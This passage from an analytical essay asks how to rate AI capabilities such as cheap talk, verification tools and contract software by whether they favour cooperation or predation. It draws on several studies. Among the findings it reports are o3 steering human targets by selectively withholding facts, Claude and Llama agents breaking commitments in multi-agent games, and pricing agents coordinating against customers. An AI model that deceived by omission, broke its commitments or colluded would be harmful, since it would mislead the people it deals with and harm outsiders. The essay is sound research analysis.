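The suggestion about contracts holds for the people who sign them if each could have refused without facing a threat. It holds for everyone else only if someone, such as a court or a regulator with the power to cancel the contract, can object on their behalf. Unilateral commitments have to be judged case by case, as the law already does. It enforces some one-sided promises but, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, it typically does not let someone who makes a threat arrange to be jailed for failing to carry it out.

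### Communication that a receiver can ignore

Dafoe and colleagues think cheap talk may favor cooperation because nobody has to act on it. An agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it on balance. If liars make a channel useless, people stop listening, so a channel that people keep using should help them.

Even if this works perfectly, it only limits deception. Suppose an agent gains 5 from each honest message it acts on and loses 10 from each lie. If 33 of 100 messages are lies, it still comes out slightly ahead, because 67 × 5 − 33 × 10 = 5. The agent is therefore right to keep listening, even though liars can continue to cancel most of its gain from the honest messages.

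The argument also assumes that the receiver can tell when listening does more harm than good. If 40 of the 100 messages are lies, the agent gains 300 and loses 400, so it should stop listening. But if it notices only half of the lies, it will count a loss of 200 and conclude that listening brings a net gain of 100.

In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, the persuaders tried to convince people instead of a program. The researchers gave these targets values to act on and offered them $1 each time they chose the best option, but their bonuses averaged only 9 cents. When the persuaders had to work out what their targets knew and valued, o3 succeeded 51 percent of the time and humans 34 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave the persuaders this information, o3 succeeded 66 percent of the time and humans 35 percent, a difference too large to attribute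 to chance.

In a third experiment, the targets used their own values. With the extra information, o3 succeeded in 94 percent of its games, compared with 54 percent for human persuaders, though o3 played only 18 games in that condition. When it didn't already know what its targets cared about, it rarely asked and instead gave them a lot of information. A model can therefore be persuasive without understanding its audience well, so a low score for understanding would be weak evidence that it can't persuade people.

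These results do not show that the targets would have done better by ignoring the persuader. Moore and colleagues compared people's choices with what the program would have chosen after the same messages. People almost never chose worse than the program and chose better 19 percent of the time. In some games, the persuader's proposal was better for the target than the target's first choice.

For example, suppose a target's first choice is worth 0, the persuader's proposal 1 and the best proposal 2. The target gains 1 by listening, so they should not ignore the persuader, but they still end up with 1 less than they could have had if the persuader hides the facts about the best proposal. The experiment is therefore better evidence of steering by selective disclosure than of targets ending up worse off for listening. It also could not show whether people would have chosen to ignore the persuader,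 because they were instructed to listen.

A receiver might instead learn from experience whom to ignore. *When Agents Lie* (2026) suggests this can be difficult with language models. It records how often groups of models broke their commitments over ten rounds of various games. In a game called Diners, Claude agents broke all of their commitments in the first round but only 6 percent in the second. A receiver who gave up on them after the first round would have stopped listening just as they became more reliable. Llama agents broke about 98 percent of their commitments in Diners and about 10 percent in a game about a shared resource, so their record in one game was a poor guide to the other. Some of these broken commitments may have done the receiver no harm.

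Skill at cheap talk is probably cooperation-biased when receivers soon find out whether a message was true, deal with the same sender many times in similar circumstances, and lose little by ignoring a message. Two delivery robots that tell each other about blocked roads meet all three conditions. Someone who takes advice about a pension may not learn for decades whether it was good, and a fraud victim may hear from the sender only once.

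Being able to ignore a channel also doesn't protect people outside it. Two pricing agents that use a channel to coordinate higher prices will benefit greatly, while their customers pay more and receive no messages they could ignore.

### Verification tools and trusted mediators

A device that only confirms facts is the closest AI counterpart to a fort that can't move, because it can't take anything from anyone by itself. Dafoe and colleagues include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations among the advances that may help honest people more than deceivers. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could provide evidence after an accident.

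Verification can even replace a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two countries that dispute a territory and both trust a war simulator. Suppose the territory is worth 100, one country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War then has an expected value of 50 for the stronger country and 30 for the weaker one. Letting the simulator pick a winner with the same odds raises these values to 60 and 40. The loser still has to give up the territory, so the simulator helps only if both countries can also commit to accept its result.

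Predators can use such tools too, most obviously to prove that a threat is real. A blackmailer who can prove he has stolen photographs will get more money than one whose victim suspects a bluff. Visibility also makes commitments more effective. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda points out that a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. But it also notes that countries that watch each other closely are more likely to discover a dangerous commitment device while someone is still building it. Openness can therefore either help prevent a commitment race or make one more attractive.

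Software agents could read or simulate each other's programs. According to the research that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews, simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

A cartel would also benefit from verification. Its members are tempted to give secret discounts, and a mediator that checked every sale would remove the temptation. The mediator would be serving its intended purpose, which is to let parties who distrust each other keep an agreement.

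Proving that each statement is true also does not stop someone from misleading by omission, as in the persuasion game. A device that certified every revealed fact might even help the persuader, because the target would trust an incomplete account more.

Some people also need to keep facts private. In one of Hua and colleagues' games, the buyer's agent, before training, revealed its budget or maximum price in 62 percent of its opening messages, which left it almost no room to bargain. A seller that could demand proof of every buyer's budget would have this advantage every time. Dafoe and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let people use information for one narrow purpose while keeping the rest private. With such a method, a buyer could prove that it can pay the agreed price without revealing how much more it could have paid.

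A mediator also has its own interests. Suppose two people submit sealed bids of $100 and $60 for a painting, and the higher bidder must pay the lower bid. An auctioneer who sees both bids could invent a third bid of $95 and collect $35 more. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Akbarpour and Li showing that many standard auction designs fail if the auctioneer can exploit information this way, unless something else binds the auctioneer. Calling a mediator "trusted" therefore presupposes that this problem has been solved.

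The verdict is still more favorable than for the other three capabilities, as long as the tool is narrow. A device that shows only whether both sides kept a treaty gives a predator little to exploit. The verdict is less favorable for a general ability to inspect other agents, which can expose a budget or a weakness as easily as a broken promise. Even a narrow tool can help a party that has other means of doing harm, just as a fort can free troops to attack elsewhere.

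### Restricted tools and general skills

In all four cases, raters can be more confident about a tool with built-in limits than about a general skill. Rating "skill at making commitments" requires predicting who will use it and for what. Contract software that binds people only after all of them have signed is easier to rate because its design includes one of the conditions for a good result. An engineer can check whether the software ever binds someone without a signature.

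*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on safe Pareto improvements, which are restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to harm any party to the interaction. The guarantee doesn't extend to outsiders, so a cartel's customers would still need separate protection.

Restrictions also rule out some good uses. Software that allowed only multilateral commitments would prevent a firm from committing to a technical standard on its own. If it also required the consent of everyone a contract affects, it would stop most cartels, but it would also let a bakery block a competitor from signing a lease across the street.

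A rating of a restricted tool is valid only while the restriction lasts. If anyone can copy the contract software and delete the rule about signatures, we can infer little about the copy from the original's rating. Fortresses are hard to turn into tanks, but a programmer might need only an afternoon to turn a contract system into a tool for making threats. A rating therefore has to cover both what the tool does with its limits in place and how hard those limits are to remove.

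## What a usable rating would have to state

A bare label such as "cooperation-biased" leaves out several facts, including how easily someone can remove a tool's limits. The failures at Geneva and the recent record in cybersecurity suggest what else a rating should include.

### The entries

A rating should state who interacts, what they can win or lose, and whether they expect to meet again. In the invented military exercise, one weapon helped the attacker on a plain and the defender in the mountains. Simulated agents can show a similar reversal. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), planning further ahead could greatly increase cooperation when agents expected their partners to return it, and slightly reduce it when they expected little in return. A single rating for "planning" would average these two effects, even though they occur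 under different conditions.

A rating should also specify who has the capability and how good each side is at using it. Skill levels matter even when the sides are equal, because the balance between them can change as both improve, as it did for the armies at the ten mountain passes.

A usable rating would also have to state the target's countermeasures and how long they take to put in place. An AI that can imitate a chief executive's voice is much less dangerous to a company that calls back to confirm every large transfer than to one that doesn't.

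A rating should also state which outcome it measures and whose welfare counts. *Interactions across multiple games* (2025) models people who play both a "good" game, in which their cooperation benefits society, and a "bad" one, in which it does harm. For example, officials might work together to build a road or to take bribes. Suppose they play the good game 70 percent of the time, and cooperation benefits society by 10 in the good game and harms it by 30 in the bad one. Cooperating in both games yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so society would be better off if they never cooperated. Cooperating only in the good game would be best. A rating should also list predators' gains and victims' losses separately, so that readers who disagree about whether a swindler's profit counts can calculate their own totals.

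Whether a capability helps depends on what would have happened without it. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, argue that we judge whether one person helped another by considering both what would have happened otherwise and what the person intended. A rating should therefore name the alternative it uses for comparison, such as no tool, a narrower tool, or the same tool a year later. A contract system might rate well compared with having no way to make agreements but poorly compared with a system that also protects outsiders.

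Finally, a rating needs a review date. A rating that assumed only selected defenders had a model as capable as Mythos Preview might have been out of date in about half a year, when open models caught up.

### The raters

At the Geneva disarmament conference, countries classified weapons to suit their own interests. Naval powers said battleships were not offensive, while a country without an air force called all military aircraft offensive. AI companies have similar interests when they rate their own products or those of competitors. Raters should therefore disclose who pays them and what they would gain from each result, so that readers know where to look for bias, even though disclosure doesn't remove it.

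At least two raters should also work separately and publish how often they agree beyond chance. If each calls 80 percent of capabilities cooperation-biased, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time even if they chose at random, so 70 percent agreement would mean very little. Comparing their answers entry by entry would be more useful than comparing only their verdicts. For example, they might agree about everything except whether the target has a workable defense, and further tests could then focus on that.

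### Rules that sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* provides some of the best current evidence on how the rules of an interaction affect cooperation. It tested six language models in four games, with instructions to maximize their own points. In each game, everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but self-interest leads players away from cooperation. The study then changed the surrounding rules while keeping the games and models the same.

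Under repetition, the same players met again and could see what had happened in recent rounds. Under reputation, they met new partners and saw their records. Under mediation, a player could let a third party choose for it, and the third party's choice depended on who else had delegated. Contracts made players pay one another depending on what they did. The models proposed and voted on the mediators' plans and the contracts, and each player could reject the winning contract.

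In the study's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both sign a contract that transfers 2 from a lone defector to the other player. A lone defector then gets 1 and the other player gets 2, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

In theory, all four kinds of rules can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, if players under repetition or reputation are likely enough to play again. But universal defection is also stable, so only an experiment can show what the models will do. In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

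| Rules | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These scores mainly measure the effect of the surroundings. They are weak evidence about propensity, because the researchers told every model to pursue its own points, but they are some evidence about capability. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which choice was best but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable."

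The ranking applies to the particular versions of the rules that the researchers built. Tewolde, one of the study's lead authors, suggests in the summary *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation may have done badly partly because the models had no way to agree on what a good record was.

The study reports unequal gains but does not show whether any were predatory. In the public goods game, each of three players gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. With contracts available, the average payoff was 1.44, close to full cooperation, but a high average can hide a player who does badly. Claude averaged only 0.85, less than if nobody had contributed, though that figure is very uncertain, with a reported margin of 0.62 either way. Alibaba's small Qwen model averaged 1.78. Full cooperation produces the largest possible total, so a model can average more than 1.5 only if others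 get less than that. Qwen could have done so by free-riding or by collecting payments, and the averages don't show which.

None of the games includes a third party whom cooperation could harm. The researchers warn that their methods could also support collusion. Tewolde describes ongoing work on harm to third parties and the exploitation of weaker agents.

### Cooperation compared with self-interest

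*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) proposes a formal measure that defines an agent's cooperation by contrast with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in the same position, within a chosen horizon of time and space. To calculate that outcome, the paper takes the other agents' behavior as given, which turns a game among several agents into a planning problem for one.

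Suppose a farmer shares a well with a village. A selfish farmer would take so much water that the village's total harvest would be 80, but this farmer takes less and the harvest is 100, so the restraint counts as cooperation. If the neighbors would have cut off anyone who took too much, a selfish farmer would also have held back, and the same restraint would no longer count. The planning horizon matters for a similar reason, because a selfish farmer who plans for ten years may save water that one who plans for a week would use.

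Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to a range of behaviors in social dilemmas and predator-prey simulations. The measure describes what an agent does, given its surroundings. Results from many situations would be evidence of the agent's propensity to cooperate, but a low score would not show that it is unable to.

The measure also doesn't isolate predatory gains. An agent that steals whenever it would gain from doing so matches the benchmark, because a self-interested actor would do the same. An honest trader who has no reason to do anyone a favor also matches it. A rating that used this measure would need a separate entry for what the agent took from others.

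### An early test of exploitation

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested both how well agents did together and how much an attacker could take from them. It adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. In the adapted version, each player scores one point a year for every supply center it controls, minus one for every military unit it has. Players therefore gain by disarming, but disarming makes them easier to invade.

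To score a group, Mukobi and colleagues multiplied the players' points together, which penalizes inequality. Two players with 5 points each score 25, while two players with 9 and 1 score 9. They then replaced one or two players with programs that cooperated until the others had disarmed and then attacked. The best models of the time achieved high welfare when they played against copies of themselves, but a single attacker could exploit them. The models kept attributing peaceful motives to attackers long after the attacks had begun.

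The benchmark is meant to measure capability, but its scores also reflect propensity, because a model may fail to defend itself through lack of skill or through a tendency to trust. It records what attackers gain, but the attackers relied on a separately trained program for their invasions, so the results show how vulnerable the models were rather than how well they could exploit others. Mukobi and colleagues left distinguishing cooperation from collusion to future work.

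Even a rating of friendly behavior should record exploitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants who study propensities to consider exploitability, because people are unlikely to deploy an agent that always cooperates and lets others take advantage of it.

### A rating for a contract tool

The following illustrative rating is for software that lets AI agents sign contracts that bind them only after everyone has signed.

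| Entry | Illustrative rating | Evidence available today |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Two or three agents that could all gain by cooperating but are tempted not to; nobody has made a threat beforehand | Good for simple games, none for real markets |
| Who has it, and at what level | Every party can use the tool, with agents of similar ability | Partial: *CoopEval* mixed strong and weak models |
| Countermeasures | Any party can refuse; a regulator can cancel the contract; copies can't omit the signature rule | Tests of refusal only |
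| Outcome and whose welfare counts | Each signer's gain or loss, and any loss to outsiders | Signers' payoffs only |
| Alternative | The same agents without the tool | Good: an average score of 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 without |
| Raters | Two separate teams that don't sell the tool | None |
| Review | In six months, or as soon as someone removes the signature rule | A judgment, based on how fast models change |
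| Verdict | Favors cooperation among signers compared with having no tool; no verdict on outsiders | Holds for simple games |

Theory supports the requirement that everyone sign. *CoopEval* cites work by Jackson and Wilkie showing that letting players promise payments unilaterally does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the right to refuse protects only agents that can recognize a bad contract, and Claude's result in the public goods game is a reason to doubt that agents always can.

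Agents also have to write contracts that work. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the others did. In a game about trusting a partner with an investment, most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50 to 67 percent of the time. The rating might therefore change if the software supplied tested contracts instead of letting agents write their own.

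The most serious gap is the effect on outsiders. Researchers could start to fill it by adding a customer to a game between two sellers and comparing the prices the customer pays with and without the tool. If the sellers used contracts to raise prices, the tool could be rated favorably for shared projects and unfavorably for pricing.

### Keeping the overall balance

People who agree on these entries might still disagree about whether to combine them. Glaser and Kaufmann kept the overall military balance but defined it more strictly, partly by assuming that each side makes the best use of its options. A similar rating for an AI capability would estimate its total effect on welfare if everyone used it as well as possible.

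The best argument for such a rating is that people have to choose. A funder who can pay for only one project has to weigh separate entries against one another, and a strict definition makes the weights explicit. Assuming the best use also prevents one badly written prompt from changing the rating.

In *CoopEval*, all the rules could in theory sustain full cooperation, but the models' average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. Scores under repetition, mediation and contracts all came close to 1 after simulated selection. Assuming best use may therefore predict how agents in a competitive market will eventually behave, but be a poor guide to how they behave at first.

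An accurate rating of the overall balance can also be a poor guide to welfare, as the U-shaped curve in the model by Trager and his coauthors illustrates.

### Using narrower variables

Levy advised scholars of war to drop the overall balance and study the narrower variables that others had combined into it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a similar approach to AI. It lists properties such as credibility, coerciveness and exploitability, and proposes that researchers study how each affects interactions and how much of it an agent has. The list does not label any property good or bad, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent.

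The strongest reason to focus on a narrow property is that researchers can test it with many different tasks. A familiar game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma probably appears in a model's training data, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. A result that holds across many tasks is less likely to come from either problem.

Researchers who rate each property separately still have to work out how the properties combine. For example, the effect of an agent's credibility depends partly on how good the agent is at coercion. The foundation's list has 27 properties, which form 351 pairs, and researchers can't test every pair in every setting. They would have to choose the combinations that matter most, which requires some of the same judgment as an overall rating.

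### Rating decisions instead

A third option is to rate decisions about access, release and institutions instead of capabilities. People control these decisions, and a specific decision already fixes many of the details a rating would have to state. For example, it is hard to say whether skill at breaking signature schemes is good or bad, but much easier to judge a decision to use that skill on HAWK before anyone depended on it and to tell the designers first.

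For institutions, Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards," based on the documents AI companies publish about their models. Each card would describe what a set of rules requires, what it guarantees in theory, how it performed in tests and which safety failures testers saw. A marketplace operator could use the cards to choose between contracts and a reputation system without having to change the goals of the agents trading there.

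However, the effect of an institution depends on what agents can do. Mediation worked well for Claude and Gemini but badly for GPT-4o, so a card based only on the stronger models would mislead anyone whose users had weaker ones. Ratings of decisions also give little help to a funder who has to choose a research topic years before there is anything to release. Some decisions are also permanent. If a developer publishes a model's weights because of a favorable rating, nobody can recall the copies after a less favorable review.
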